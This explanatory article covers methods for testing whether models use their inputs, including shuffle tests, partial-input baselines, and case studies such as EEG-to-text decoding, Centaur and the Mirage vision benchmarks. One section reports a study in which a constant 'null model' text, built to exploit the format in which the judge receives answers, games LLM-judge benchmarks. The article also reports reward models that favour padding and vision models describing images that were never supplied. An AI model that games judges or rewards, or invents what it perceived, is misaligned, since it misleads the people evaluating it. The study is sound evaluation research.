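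Bayizere had written an automatic check for this kind of collapse, but it didn't trigger because it looked for a precision below 0.5. The baseline depends on the mix of cases, so the threshold has to be based on the test set. The replacement rule requires, among other things, a macro F1 above 2/3. F1 combines precision and recall into a score from 0 to 1, and macro F1 is its average over the classes. If a model never predicts one of three classes, its macro F1 can't exceed (1 + 1 + 0)/3. A model that almost never predicts a class can still pass. The test set's 17,942 messages were generated from only nine sentences, so these figures are very poor evidence about the model, though they are good evidence about the acceptance rule.

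### Constant answers and AI judges

Open-ended questions often have no reference answer, so many benchmarks use a language model as the judge. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested a "null model", which returns the same text for every instruction, on three of these benchmarks. AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard-Auto report how often the judge prefers a model's answer to a reference model's, and MT-Bench gives marks from 1 to 10. The judge was a version of GPT-4 from late 2023.

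| Benchmark | Null model | Best verified model before October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled win rate | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto, win rate | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench, score | 9.55 | 8.96 |

An ordinary constant answer would not have achieved this. Zheng and colleagues first tried texts containing only self-praise or a request for a high mark, and these won less than 1% of the comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0. The successful text exploited the format in which the judge receives the answers to disrupt its comparison of them. They then improved the text with an automated search that used public instructions but none from the benchmarks. This result is about deliberate cheating, and a model that had collapsed by accident onto some bland answer would probably have done badly.

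AlpacaEval 2.0 controls for length to stop models from winning by being wordy. This control raised the win rate of the null model, whose answer was short, from 76.9% to 86.5%.

Agreement with human preferences didn't protect the judges either. Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an open model, matched the majority human preference in 68.8% of cases, about as often as GPT-4 did, yet the null model reached a 95.1% win rate when Llama was the judge. Researchers usually validate a judge on sincere answers from ordinary models, which doesn't show how the judge treats an answer that no ordinary model would give.

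Zheng and colleagues tried two defences. The first was to keep the judge's instructions secret and publish only reworded versions. A text developed on the reworded versions still won 92.1% of the comparisons under the hidden original, with the smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the judge. The second was to reject texts with high perplexity, meaning those to which a language model assigns low probability. They set the threshold high enough to accept all of the reference model's answers, but it also accepted a hand-written version of the null model's text that had a win rate of 76.8%. A stricter threshold might reject that text, along with some genuine answers.

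Checking for identical outputs would expose the null model immediately. It would not catch someone who appends the same text to real answers, which also worked when Zheng and colleagues tried it with answers from GPT-3.5. The judges in these experiments are now old, so the exact win rates may not apply to current judges.

### Reward models that ignore the prompt

A reward model is a judge that developers use in training. It gives a number r(x, y) to a response y to a prompt x, and the language model learns to produce responses with high numbers. Developers commonly train the reward model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, for which people have said which one they prefer. The model's probability that the first response wins is

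1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂))),

so only the difference between the two rewards matters. Suppose we write the reward as a sum of three parts:

r(x, y) = a(y) + b(x) + c(x, y)

Here a is the general appeal of the response, b depends only on the prompt, and c measures how well the response fits the prompt. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so b cancels. If both address the prompt reasonably well, c is similar for both and mostly cancels. The difference in score then comes mostly from a, which covers things like length, tone and layout. A reward model with c = 0 ignores the prompt when comparing responses, but it could still predict many human preferences correctly.

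A rule that always picks the longer response, without reading the prompt, is a much stronger baseline than guessing, which scores 50%. In the human annotations for AlpacaEval that Zheng and colleagues use, people preferred the longer response 64% of the time. An individual annotator agreed with the majority of the others 65.7% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 69.2% of the time. The 64% isn't strictly comparable to the other two figures, because it is based on single preferences rather than majorities.

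A prompt-blind reward model can also cause input-insensitivity. If c = 0, the response with the highest reward is the same for every prompt, so a language model that maximised the reward perfectly would give that response every time. Developers penalise the language model for drifting far from its starting point, which limits the problem, but milder versions still occur. Corbière and colleagues mention a project that used GREEN, a metric for radiology reports, as a training reward. It rewarded reports that were up to 2.5 times longer, mostly because of repetition. GREEN compares each report with a reference, so its score depends on the case, but padding is a property of the response alone.

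Accuracy on ordinary pairs can't separate a from c. Two other tests can help: offering the reward model a plain answer to the right question and a polished answer to a different one, or training a second reward model without the prompts and measuring how much less accurate it is than the first.

### Choosing the constant

The strongest constant depends on the metric.

| Metric | Best constant |
|---|---|
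| Mean squared error | The mean |
| Mean absolute error | The median |
| Accuracy | The most common class |
| F1 for one class | Always that class |
| Squared error of a predicted probability | The frequency of the event |
| Text overlap, or marks from a judge | A fixed text, found by searching |

The median minimises the mean absolute error because raising a guess slightly moves it closer to every value above it and the same amount further from every value below it. The error stops falling once half the values lie on each side. Say five patients stay in hospital for 1, 1, 1, 3 and 19 days. Always guessing the mean, 5, gives a mean absolute error of 5.6, while always guessing the median, 1, gives 4. A model with an error of 5 would look useful compared with the mean, but it does worse than always guessing the median.

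The F1 of a constant answer is easy to misjudge because it depends on how common the predicted class is. Always forecasting a tornado would have given Finley an F1 of only 0.036, but always predicting a class that makes up 70% of the cases gives an F1 of 0.82.

The constant should come from the training data, since a forecaster doesn't know the test data in advance. In 1889, the meteorologist H. H. Clayton criticized Gilbert's formula for taking the frequency of tornadoes from the period Finley was forecasting instead of from earlier records.

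Random answers are a weaker baseline than the best constant. Someone who warned of tornadoes at random, at the rate they occurred, would have been right 96.4% of the time. Finley was more accurate than that, but less accurate than always answering "no tornado". *Radiological Report Generation as Grounded Set Prediction* (2026) includes three baselines that don't use the image: a fixed normal report, the most common report in a sample of the training data, and a report drawn at random for each patient.

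When the output is text, one constant answer's low score is only weak evidence that no constant can score well, because another may score better. Someone who tested AlpacaEval 2.0 only with self-praising texts would have wrongly concluded that constant answers can't win on it.

Beating the best constant shows only that a model's outputs vary in some useful way, and that variation may come from the wrong part of the input. The drug averages beat any single constant without using the tumour, and a text-only model can do the same on an image benchmark without seeing an image. In cell biology, where the mean baseline has matched or beaten several elaborate models, a model could beat that baseline by recognising the type of cell. A model can also beat a constant without being useful in practice. Corbière and colleagues point out that a draft with fewer errors than the normal template may still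 not save a radiologist any time, and they propose measuring how long radiologists take to read and correct each draft.

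## How can one test whether a model uses an input?

To find out which part of the input makes a model's outputs vary, one can change only the conditioning input and run the model again.

### Five ways to change an input

The tests in the table all use a fully trained model. They hold the model and the context fixed and measure how much both the output and the score change.

| Test | Change to the conditioning input | Correct answers | Meaning of a null result |
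|---|---|---|---|
| Input ablation | The tester removes or blanks it | Stay the same | The model does as well without the input as with it |
| Noise replacement | Random values of the same size and format take its place | Stay the same | The content of the input makes no difference, though its presence might |
| Shuffle test | Each case receives the input of another case | Stay the same | Having the right input for the case is no help |
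| Swap test | Each case receives a valid input that requires a different answer | Change to fit the new input | If the output stays the same, the model missed a difference it should respond to |
| Graded degradation | The input loses detail in steps | Stay the same | The model does not use the detail lost so far |

For example, deleting the image from a question about it is an ablation, and giving a robot a new instruction in the same scene is a swap test.

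Degrading the input in steps can show what kind of information a model uses. If an image classifier keeps its accuracy when the photographs are very blurred, it probably relies on coarse shapes and colours. Hanad, Acheli and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Remediation Impact Prediction for Black-Box Security Ratings*, apply the idea to a model that predicts an organisation's cybersecurity rating from the results of many security checks. They hide some of the results and measure how much the predicted rating changes. Many checks don't apply to every organisation, so the training data already included short lists of results.

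Some models give different outputs when run twice on the same input. For these models, a swap or shuffle is evidence that the model uses the input only if it changes the output more than rerunning the model on the unchanged input does. Without this comparison, a chatbot that rewords its answer every time will appear sensitive to every input.

### The shuffle test

Suppose there are n cases, each with a context x, a conditioning input c and a correct answer y.

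1. Run the model on the real pairs of x and c, and compute the score S.
2. Put the conditioning inputs in a random order and hand them out again. Leave the contexts and correct answers where they are.
3. Run the model on the new pairs, record its outputs and compute the score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are B shuffled scores (999 is a common choice).
5. Compute p = (1 + number of shuffled scores at least as good as S) / (B + 1).

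This permutation p-value estimates how often a random pairing would score as well as the real one if the pairing made no difference. Adding 1 counts the real pairing as one of the possible orders, so p can't be zero. If the model ignores c completely, every shuffled score equals S and p is 1.

In the earlier example, a gene's activity after four perturbations is 2, 4, 6 and 8, and the model predicts 3, 4, 6 and 7, so its mean squared error is 0.5. If we swap the first two inputs with each other, and the last two with each other, the model predicts 4, 3, 7 and 6, and its error rises to 2.5. Four inputs have only 24 possible orders, so we can try them all instead of sampling. The real order has the lowest error of the 24, so p = 1/24, or 0.042. With three inputs, p could never fall below 1/6, however good the model.

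A small p-value doesn't mean that the input has a large effect. The nearly constant predictions 4.97, 4.99, 5.01 and 5.03 also have their lowest error in the real order, so they get the same p-value of 0.042. But their average error over all 24 orders is 5.00, compared with 4.90 for the real order. For the first model, the average error over all orders is 7.5, compared with 0.5 for the real order.

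That error of 7.5 is higher than the 5 that a constant prediction would give. After the shuffle, the predictions are unrelated to the true values, so their variance (2.5) adds to the variance of the true values (5). Shuffling removes the correct information and also puts wrong information in its place. The rise in error therefore overstates how much higher the error would be if the model had been trained without the input.

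Cases from the same person are not independent, so the tester should move that person's inputs as a block. Some researchers allow only shuffles in which no case keeps its own input. This makes the size of the effect easier to interpret, but the tester must use unrestricted shuffles to calculate the p-value in step 5, because the real order has to be one of the possible draws.

### Why both the output and the score matter

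A model's outputs can change while its score stays the same. Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions about images and gets 60 right. Shuffling the images among the questions changes 20 of its answers, 10 from right to wrong and 10 from wrong to right. Accuracy is still 60%, so the model is using the images, but not in a way that improves its accuracy.

The score can also change while the output stays the same. Suppose a model is shown 50 photographs of red cars and correctly gives the colour as red. The tester swaps in photographs of blue cars, and the model still answers "red", so its accuracy falls from 100% to 0%. A large drop in the score is evidence that the model uses the input in a shuffle test, but here it is evidence that the model doesn't, because its answers stayed the same when the correct answers changed.

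The same thing can happen on a smaller scale when the score depends on probabilities. A model may lower its confidence in an answer from 0.9 to 0.6 and still give that answer, so someone who records only the answers will miss the change.

### Unfamiliar inputs

Blanks and noise are usually unlike anything the model met in training, so the score may drop because the input is strange, not because the model was using the real one. Suppose a formula fitted to adults predicts weight in kilograms as 0.9 times height in centimetres, minus 85. It predicts 68 kg for someone 170 cm tall, but −85 kg if a tester blanks the height by setting it to zero. That enormous error is a poor measure of how much height helps predict weight. A more complicated model could even give the same answer for every real photograph and a different one for a black rectangle.

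This objection is much weaker against a null result. If neither a blank input nor noise changes the output, then the strangeness of those inputs hasn't changed it either.

One test is to train a second model without the input, so that its absence at test time matches training. *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?* (Xie, 2026) traces this control to a 2019 method by Sara Hooker and colleagues, who retrained image models after removing parts of the input. The retrained model is a partial-input baseline, and the difference between its score and the full model's estimates what the input adds.

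If a model retrained without an input performs just as well, the input is dispensable, but the original model may still use it. Suppose a model predicts ice on a road by averaging the readings of two thermometers that nearly always agree. A model retrained with only one thermometer would be almost as accurate, even though the original uses both.

One can also replace the input with a valid one from another case. Although each input is then familiar, the model may receive an unfamiliar combination, such as when a robot in a kitchen is told to fetch a tool that only the workshop has. Swapping inputs only between cases with similar contexts reduces this problem, but it isn't possible if every scene in the data has only one instruction.

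### Decoding text from brain signals

Electroencephalography (EEG) measures the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Several research groups have built models to turn these signals into text, hoping to help people who can't speak. Jo, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?*, tested a prominent design on recordings of people reading film reviews and Wikipedia sentences. For each word the person looked at, the decoder received 840 numbers summarising the EEG. A pretrained language model then wrote the sentence one word at a time.

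Jo and colleagues trained the decoder on either EEG or random numbers and tested each version on both. Testing the EEG-trained decoder on random numbers is noise replacement. Training and testing on random numbers is the retraining control, because a decoder can't learn anything about a sentence from them.

They also varied the evaluation. Earlier researchers had used teacher forcing, in which, before each new word, the decoder receives the correct preceding words instead of its own. This is a normal way to train a language model, but a decoder in actual use couldn't rely on it, because nobody would know the correct words. The table shows BLEU-1 scores for BART, one of three language models they tried. BLEU-1 is roughly the percentage of the decoder's words that also occur in the real sentence.

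| Trained on | Tested on | With teacher forcing | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | EEG | 39.31 | 13.69 |
| EEG | Noise | 39.34 | 13.87 |
| Noise | EEG | 39.67 | 14.05 |
| Noise | Noise | 39.69 | 14.22 |

Teacher forcing nearly tripled the score. The brain signals did not improve it, since the decoder trained and tested on noise scored slightly higher than the one trained and tested on EEG. For one film review, the two decoders produced exactly the same string of words under teacher forcing. Without teacher forcing, the EEG decoder output "He was elected to the United States House of Representatives in 1946" for the same review. The noise decoder's output also began with "He was" and described someone's education.

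Under teacher forcing, the decoder still responded to part of its input, the correct preceding words. A language model can often guess the next word from those, so an evaluation with teacher forcing mostly measures how well it guesses.

The results for T5, another of the language models, are slightly ambiguous. Without teacher forcing, the EEG-trained version scored 16.64 on EEG and 15.42 on noise, and the gap was similar for a second mix of reading tasks. The comparison has no margins of error, so the gap could be chance or a slight sensitivity to the signal. In the second mix, retraining on noise recovered some of the loss, with the noise-only version scoring 16.26 and the EEG-only version 16.76.

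*Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) repeated the noise comparison with eight models, including several later designs. On the standard recordings, it found no statistically significant difference between EEG and noise, with or without teacher forcing.

They argue that the recordings are at fault, because EEG from the same person changes from day to day and the standard data don't repeat sentences across sessions. They therefore recorded two people silently recalling sentences over eight days, with 4 or 16 repetitions of each sentence. They also changed the task to predicting a sentence's embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and scored each model by the correlation between the predicted and true embeddings. Across the eight models, this correlation was 0.09 to 0.17 for EEG and 0.01 to 0.07 for noise.

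This is weak evidence for decoding. For all eight models, the noise scores reported for the new recordings exactly match those for the old ones, although the sentences are different. Zhang and colleagues may have reused the old noise results instead of running the control on the new data, in which case the comparison mixes two datasets. When the models had to write text from the new recordings, they scored at most 0.21 BLEU-1 points higher with EEG than with noise. Adding training sentences from outside the test set brought no improvement, so the models may be recognising familiar sentences, which is much easier than decoding new ones.

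### Centaur and the prediction of human choices

The second case, which is harder to settle, is Centaur, a language model that predicts what people will choose in psychology experiments. Binz, Akata and colleagues (*Centaur*, 2024) made it by further training Llama 3.1, an open language model with 70 billion parameters, on more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 experiments. Each prompt describes the task, then lists what one participant saw, chose and was told afterwards in each trial. Centaur predicted the choices of new participants better than most models that psychologists had designed for the individual tasks.

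People's choices are often predictable from their earlier choices, so a model could do well without using the task. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found that Centaur still beat the specialised models on some tasks when the prompt contained no task. On other tasks, it did worse than those models when the earlier choices were missing.

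In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) altered the prompts for the four tasks on which Centaur had done best. One version removed the instructions but kept the description of each trial, another kept only the choices, and a third replaced the instructions with a command to always answer "J".

Centaur beat the specialised models on all four tasks both without instructions and with the misleading instruction. When given only the choices, it beat them on two. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand the instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues.

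Their results don't show that Centaur ignores the task, though. Testing that requires comparing Centaur's scores on the altered prompts with its scores on the full prompt, and it did significantly worse on the altered prompts in all twelve comparisons (three altered prompts on four tasks). If Centaur outscores a specialised model on an altered prompt, that shows only that the remaining information is useful.

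The instruction to answer "J" is also a doubtful test. Centaur is meant to predict what a participant did, and the rest of the prompt describes someone who did not press J every time. Since this person has evidently been ignoring the instruction, the best prediction is that they will continue to ignore it. A swap test needs a new input that changes the correct answer, and this instruction arguably leaves it unchanged.

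According to Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, Centaur's authors had not answered questions about Liu and Ding's findings before publication. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute told Live Science that the wider research programme survives, because the critics tested only four tasks and Centaur still did best with the full prompt. But he said the critics had shifted the burden of proof.

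Other researchers have since tested the shortcut explanation on a larger scale. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained smaller models on Centaur's data and removed parts of the prompt in steps, across 27 experiments. For each step they computed

retention = (chance error − error on reduced prompt) / (chance error − error on full prompt).

This is the skill formula again, with random guessing as the baseline and the model's own full-prompt score in place of a perfect one.

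| Prompt | Average retention over eight models |
|---|---|
| Full | 1.00 |
| Without instructions | 0.84 |
| Placeholders instead of what the person saw and was told, with minimal instructions | −0.12 |
| Earlier choices only, with minimal instructions | −0.26 |

The models needed the details of each trial but not most of the instructions. Oh and Gobet conclude that earlier choices alone are not enough to predict the next one.

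The negative values are a reason for caution. A model that has only lost information should fall to chance, which is zero retention. These models did worse than chance, so they were making confident wrong predictions, as one would expect from prompts unlike any in their training, such as those with "some points" in place of a number. The experiment is good evidence that the models used the details, since their output depended heavily on them. But it can't show how well one could predict from earlier choices alone, because that would require training a model on such prompts.

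Oh and Gobet's other test avoids strange prompts by changing only the order of earlier trials. In one experiment, people picked the odd one out from unrelated sets of three objects, so a good model should ignore the order. The trained models' predictions barely changed when the trials were reordered. In another experiment, each offer of money depended on the previous answer, so the order matters, and the predictions changed noticeably.

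Xie, one of Centaur's original critics, did run the retraining control, on simulated people whose decision rule he knew. In one version of a task, they chose repeatedly among four options whose rewards drifted over time, and their choices depended only on past rewards, apart from some random exploration. The error is the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the actual choice, so random guessing scores 1.39. A Llama model trained with the rewards had an error of 0.392, and one trained without them had an error of 0.475. By Oh and Gobet's formula, that is a retention of 0.92.

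The model that wasn't given the rewards did so well because earlier choices partly reveal what they were. Someone who keeps choosing the second option has probably been getting good rewards from it.

Xie then tested the model trained with rewards by replacing each simulated person's rewards with someone else's. The model's error rose by 0.19. The same swap raised the error of the true decision rule by 2.07, so the small effect on the model did not mean that the simulated people cared little about rewards.

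The true rule is a positive control for sensitivity, because it shows how much the predictions should change. Xie also measured how closely each model's changes in probability matched those of the true rule. A simple learning model from psychology matched the true rule's changes better than Llama did, although it predicted the choices less accurately. In a second task, where people searched a grid for rewards, Llama did better on both measures. So the model that predicts choices most accurately doesn't always respond best to a changed input.

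The swapped records were somewhat unnatural, since each person's choices no longer fitted the rewards. In ordinary data the two agree, so training does little to teach a model which to rely on when they conflict. This may explain part of Llama's weak response.

### Sensitivity is necessary but not sufficient

To do a task, a model has to respond to the relevant inputs, but it can respond to them without doing the task. Huynh's clue-giving experiment measures this gap. Every model responded to the hidden objects, but some were not distinguishably better than chance. Huynh defines item-sensitivity as the rate at which a model picks the same clue when the menu is reordered, minus the rate that its general preferences among the clues would produce.

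Huynh also measured how much each clue would help a partner find the hidden pair, on a scale from 0 for the least helpful clue on the menu to 1 for the most helpful. Picking clues at random scores 0.459 on average. In 8 of the 21 combinations of model and scoring rule, Huynh could not distinguish the model's score from this random baseline.

One of these eight was the base version of Qwen3-8B, which lacks the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. Under one scoring rule, it had the fourth-highest sensitivity of the 21 combinations, but its clues scored only 0.481. Across all 21, the correlation between sensitivity and distance from the random score was just 0.30. In five combinations, the chosen clues described the hidden objects less accurately than random clues would have.

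A result that is "not distinguishable from random" may still differ from random, since the main analysis used 125 items and the margins of error were about ±0.06. The finding that every combination was sensitive applies only to a menu of clues about size. The three other menus that Huynh tried did not show reliable sensitivity.

Huynh could detect the problem because he could calculate how helpful every clue was without using any of the models. He also scored a simple rule that compares word embeddings and doesn't reason about the partner. The rule scored 0.640, higher than every language model except the assistant version of Qwen3-8B.

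## Does a high score without the input show that the model ignores it?

Researchers often find that a partial-input baseline, a model trained without one of the inputs, still scores surprisingly well on a benchmark. This shows that the data allow a model to score well without that input, but not that a model trained on all the inputs ignores it.

### Hypothesis-only and question-only baselines

In natural language inference, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). The hypothesis alone shouldn't determine the label. But in SNLI, a dataset of 570,000 such pairs, each crowdworker read a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label.

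Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, found that the workers who wrote the hypotheses took shortcuts. They could easily write a contradiction by adding "not", or a neutral sentence by adding a purpose, such as providing for her family. For a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks, the contradiction was that she is "not taking money for any of her sticks". A model that saw only the hypotheses chose the right label 67.0% of the time, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, tested hypothesis-only models on ten datasets. On six, the models did significantly better than always choosing the most common label.

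Visual question answering has a similar history. In 2017, researchers showed that models trained on the first VQA dataset could answer correctly from the question alone, as *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (Singla, Garg and colleagues, 2026) recounts. This finding led to the more balanced VQA 2.0.

A partial-input baseline does limit how high a model that ignores the rest of the input can score. If nobody can get more than 70% from the hypotheses alone, a model that scores 91% must be using some of the premises. But it might still ignore the premise whenever the hypothesis is enough to predict the answer.

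Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested this possibility in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. Their RoBERTa model scored 91% on SNLI with both the premise and the hypothesis, and 70% with only the hypothesis. They picked 300 examples that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting model had labelled correctly, then rewrote the premise so that the correct label changed. One hypothesis was that a girl is riding her ox in a desert. They changed the premise from her walking an ox in a green field to her riding it through the Sahara.

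A model that relied only on the hypothesis would keep its old answer and score 0% on the edited examples. The full model averaged 73%. Its accuracy was lowest, at 42%, when the label changed from neutral to entailment, and was at least 76% on the other five kinds of change. It scored about 75% on 300 edited examples from a related task. So RoBERTa mostly used the premise, even where the hypothesis alone would have been enough. The fall from 91% to 73% may reflect some reliance on the hypothesis, harder examples, or both. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) extends this kind of test to more tasks and finds that how much a model relies on part of the input depends on the task and the data.

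Another test is to change only the shortcut and leave the relevant input alone. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) does this with language models that judge where an AI agent went wrong. It moves a telltale cue within the record of the agent's work without moving the error, so any change in the judge's answer must come from the cue.

### A low baseline does not clear a dataset

If a partial-input baseline scores no better than chance, the benchmark may still be easy to solve with a shortcut. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) demonstrate this in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* by adding a code letter (A, C or E) to each premise and another (B, D or F) to each hypothesis.

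| | B | D | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| C | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| E | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Every row and column contains each label once, so one letter alone carries no information about the label. A model that sees both letters can get every answer right without understanding any words. The shortcut is purely synergistic, so no partial-input baseline can find it.

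Something similar happens in real data. A classifier based on the language model BERT scored 70.1% on SNLI from the hypothesis alone and 88.3% from both sentences. When Feng and colleagues gave it the hypothesis and only the last noun of the premise, it scored 74.6%, correctly classifying 15% of the examples that the hypothesis-only version had got wrong. For instance, it learned to predict contradiction when the premise noun was "camera" and the hypothesis mentioned a crying boy, because children in the training captions tend to smile at cameras. This classifier uses the premise, but not in the intended way.

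### The Mirage study

The best-known recent test of this kind concerns vision-language models, which take both images and text. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, removed the images from six benchmarks and left the questions and instructions unchanged. They define

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images.

Without the input, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, and the medical benchmarks tended to be at the upper end.

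Models often failed to mention that the image was missing. Asadi and colleagues tested models on a separate set of 200 questions about images that didn't exist, and on average the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. When asked to estimate the size of a crowd in a missing photograph, Gemini 3 Pro answered that there were 98 people.

Asadi and colleagues also trained a partial-input baseline for ReXVQA, a benchmark of questions about chest X-rays. They trained a text-only language model with 3 billion parameters, small by current standards, on 100,000 of the benchmark's questions and answers without the X-rays. On held-out questions, it beat all the frontier models in the comparison and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

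This result seriously undermines the benchmark, but it isn't evidence that the frontier models ignored the X-rays. The small model was trained on 100,000 examples of how the benchmark's questions are worded and its wrong options chosen, which the radiologists presumably had not seen.

The wording of the prompt also affected the blind scores. One prompt gave GPT-5.1 the question as if an image were attached. The second added that the image had been removed and asked for a best guess. GPT-5.1 was less accurate with the second prompt on all three benchmarks tested. On one of them, MMMU-Pro, it scored lower with that prompt in 23 of the 30 subjects and higher in 5.

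Asadi and colleagues suggest that when a model assumes an image exists, it can exploit hidden patterns in the questions that it doesn't use when guessing. They acknowledge that they inferred this without examining the models' internal workings. The extra instruction, which also asked for a written reason, may just have made the model answer more cautiously. In either case, researchers who ask a model to guess may underestimate how much of a benchmark it can solve without images.

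### Correcting the mirage score for chance

The mirage score is inflated when random guessing scores well. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 960 questions with two options each. The best model scored 93.5% with the images, and without them every model scored between 49% and 60%. Random guessing scores 50%, so even if the best model learned nothing from the text, its mirage score would be about 50/93.5, or 53%. For the weakest models, which scored about 57% with images, guessing would give a mirage score of 88%.

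Subtracting the chance score from both accuracies fixes this:

corrected score = (accuracy without images − chance) / (accuracy with images − chance)

This is the retention formula from the Centaur experiments, applied to accuracy instead of error. It is 0 if the model does no better than chance without images, and 1 if the images add nothing. If some answers are more common than others, the baseline should be the accuracy from always giving the most common answer, instead of chance.

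The correction makes a large difference in *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (Kołos, Statkiewicz et al., 2026), which presents a benchmark of questions about Polish culture and language. The table shows the results for GPT-5.4.

| Question type | Chance | Without image | With image | Mirage score | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 50% | 52.2% | 78.7% | 66% | 8% |
| Multiple choice | 0.4% | 24.0% | 62.5% | 38% | 38% |
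| Open-ended | 0% | 7.6% | 56.6% | 13% | 13% |

By the mirage score, the yes-or-no questions look the easiest to answer without the image. After the correction, they look the hardest.

The multiple-choice figure is less certain than it seems. Kołos and colleagues ask each question several times with the options in different positions, and count it as correct only if the model is right every time. They put chance at 0.4%, which assumes a fresh guess each time. But a model that picked one option at random and chose it again wherever it appeared would be right about a quarter of the time, since the questions have 4.3 options on average. GPT-5.4 scored 24.0%, which is about the same.

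Asadi and colleagues stress that, for every model and benchmark, the accuracy without images exceeded the accuracy that the images added. In other words, every mirage score was above 50%. But one of the six benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of yes-or-no questions, so random guessing would be expected to meet this condition for any model that scored below 100% with images.

Their paper also gives how many questions three of the models answered correctly without images on three benchmarks, which is enough to calculate corrected scores. Chance accuracy is 20% for MicroVQA (microscopy) and MedXpertQA-MM (medicine), which have five options per question, and 25% for MMMU-Pro (academic subjects), which has four.

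| Benchmark | Model | Without images | With images | Mirage score | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 71% | 57% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 71% | 57% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 47% | 25% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 67% | 52% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 75% | 64% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 49% | 31% |
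| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 63% | 45% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 73% | 57% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 55% | 35% |

The average falls from 63% to 47%. So the main finding survives in a weaker form, because the models really can answer many of these questions without the images. (Two of the mirage scores are below 50%, which doesn't fit the statement about every pairing. Perhaps the counts come from a separate run.)

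A blind score depends on the model as well as the benchmark. Without images, Gemini 3 Pro scored 13 points lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro on the same MicroVQA questions. A model can get at least the higher score from the text alone, so a single model's low blind score can't show that a benchmark needs its images.

Even a corrected score of 100% wouldn't prove that a model ignores the images, since the images might only confirm what the text already suggests. Asadi and colleagues don't claim that the models never use images, and accuracy is higher with images in every row of the table, which is good evidence that the models do use them.

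### What B-Clean removes

Asadi and colleagues propose a procedure called B-Clean for comparing models fairly on such benchmarks:

1. Run every candidate model on the whole benchmark without images.
2. Remove each question that at least one candidate answered correctly.
3. Optionally, train a text-only model on the benchmark's training set and the removed questions, then remove whatever it answers correctly too.
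4. Compare the candidates, with images, on the questions that remain.

They applied it without the optional step. The accuracies in the table are for the full benchmark, followed by the remaining questions.

| Benchmark | Questions kept | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
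| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |

A lucky guess by one model is enough to remove a question. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.8³ = 49% of the questions, and with ten models, 89%. Real models tend to make similar guesses, so luck removes fewer questions than this, but it still makes the benchmarks look more compromised than they are.

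B-Clean also discards most of the evidence that a model uses images. GPT-5.1 answered about 641 MicroVQA questions correctly with images and 456 without. B-Clean keeps only 37 of the 641 and removes the other 604. GPT-5.1 got at least 148 of those 604 (604 − 456) right only when it had the image. B-Clean removed these because another model had answered them correctly without it.

The remaining questions are not a fair sample of those that need an image. Suppose 50 of the 1,042 MicroVQA questions had a wrong answer key that no model ever matched. All 50 would remain after the cleaning, and their share would rise from 5% to 21%. Very hard questions would also be more likely to remain.

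This makes the low MicroVQA scores difficult to interpret. B-Clean keeps only the questions that the models' blind answers got wrong, so a model that ignored the images and always repeated its blind answers would score exactly 0%. The actual scores of 15–23% are close to random guessing among five options, but that is the wrong comparison for judging whether the models could read the microscope images.

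Comparisons between models are also less reliable after the cleaning. Asadi and colleagues note that the ranking changed on two of the three benchmarks, where GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped second and third place. On the remaining questions, their scores differed by 2.0 points on one benchmark and 1.1 on the other. The margin of error for each score is about ±4 points, so neither swap is good evidence that one model is better. A model that wasn't among the candidates would have an unfair advantage, since nobody removed the questions it could answer without the input. Asadi and colleagues warn against comparing such a model with the candidates.

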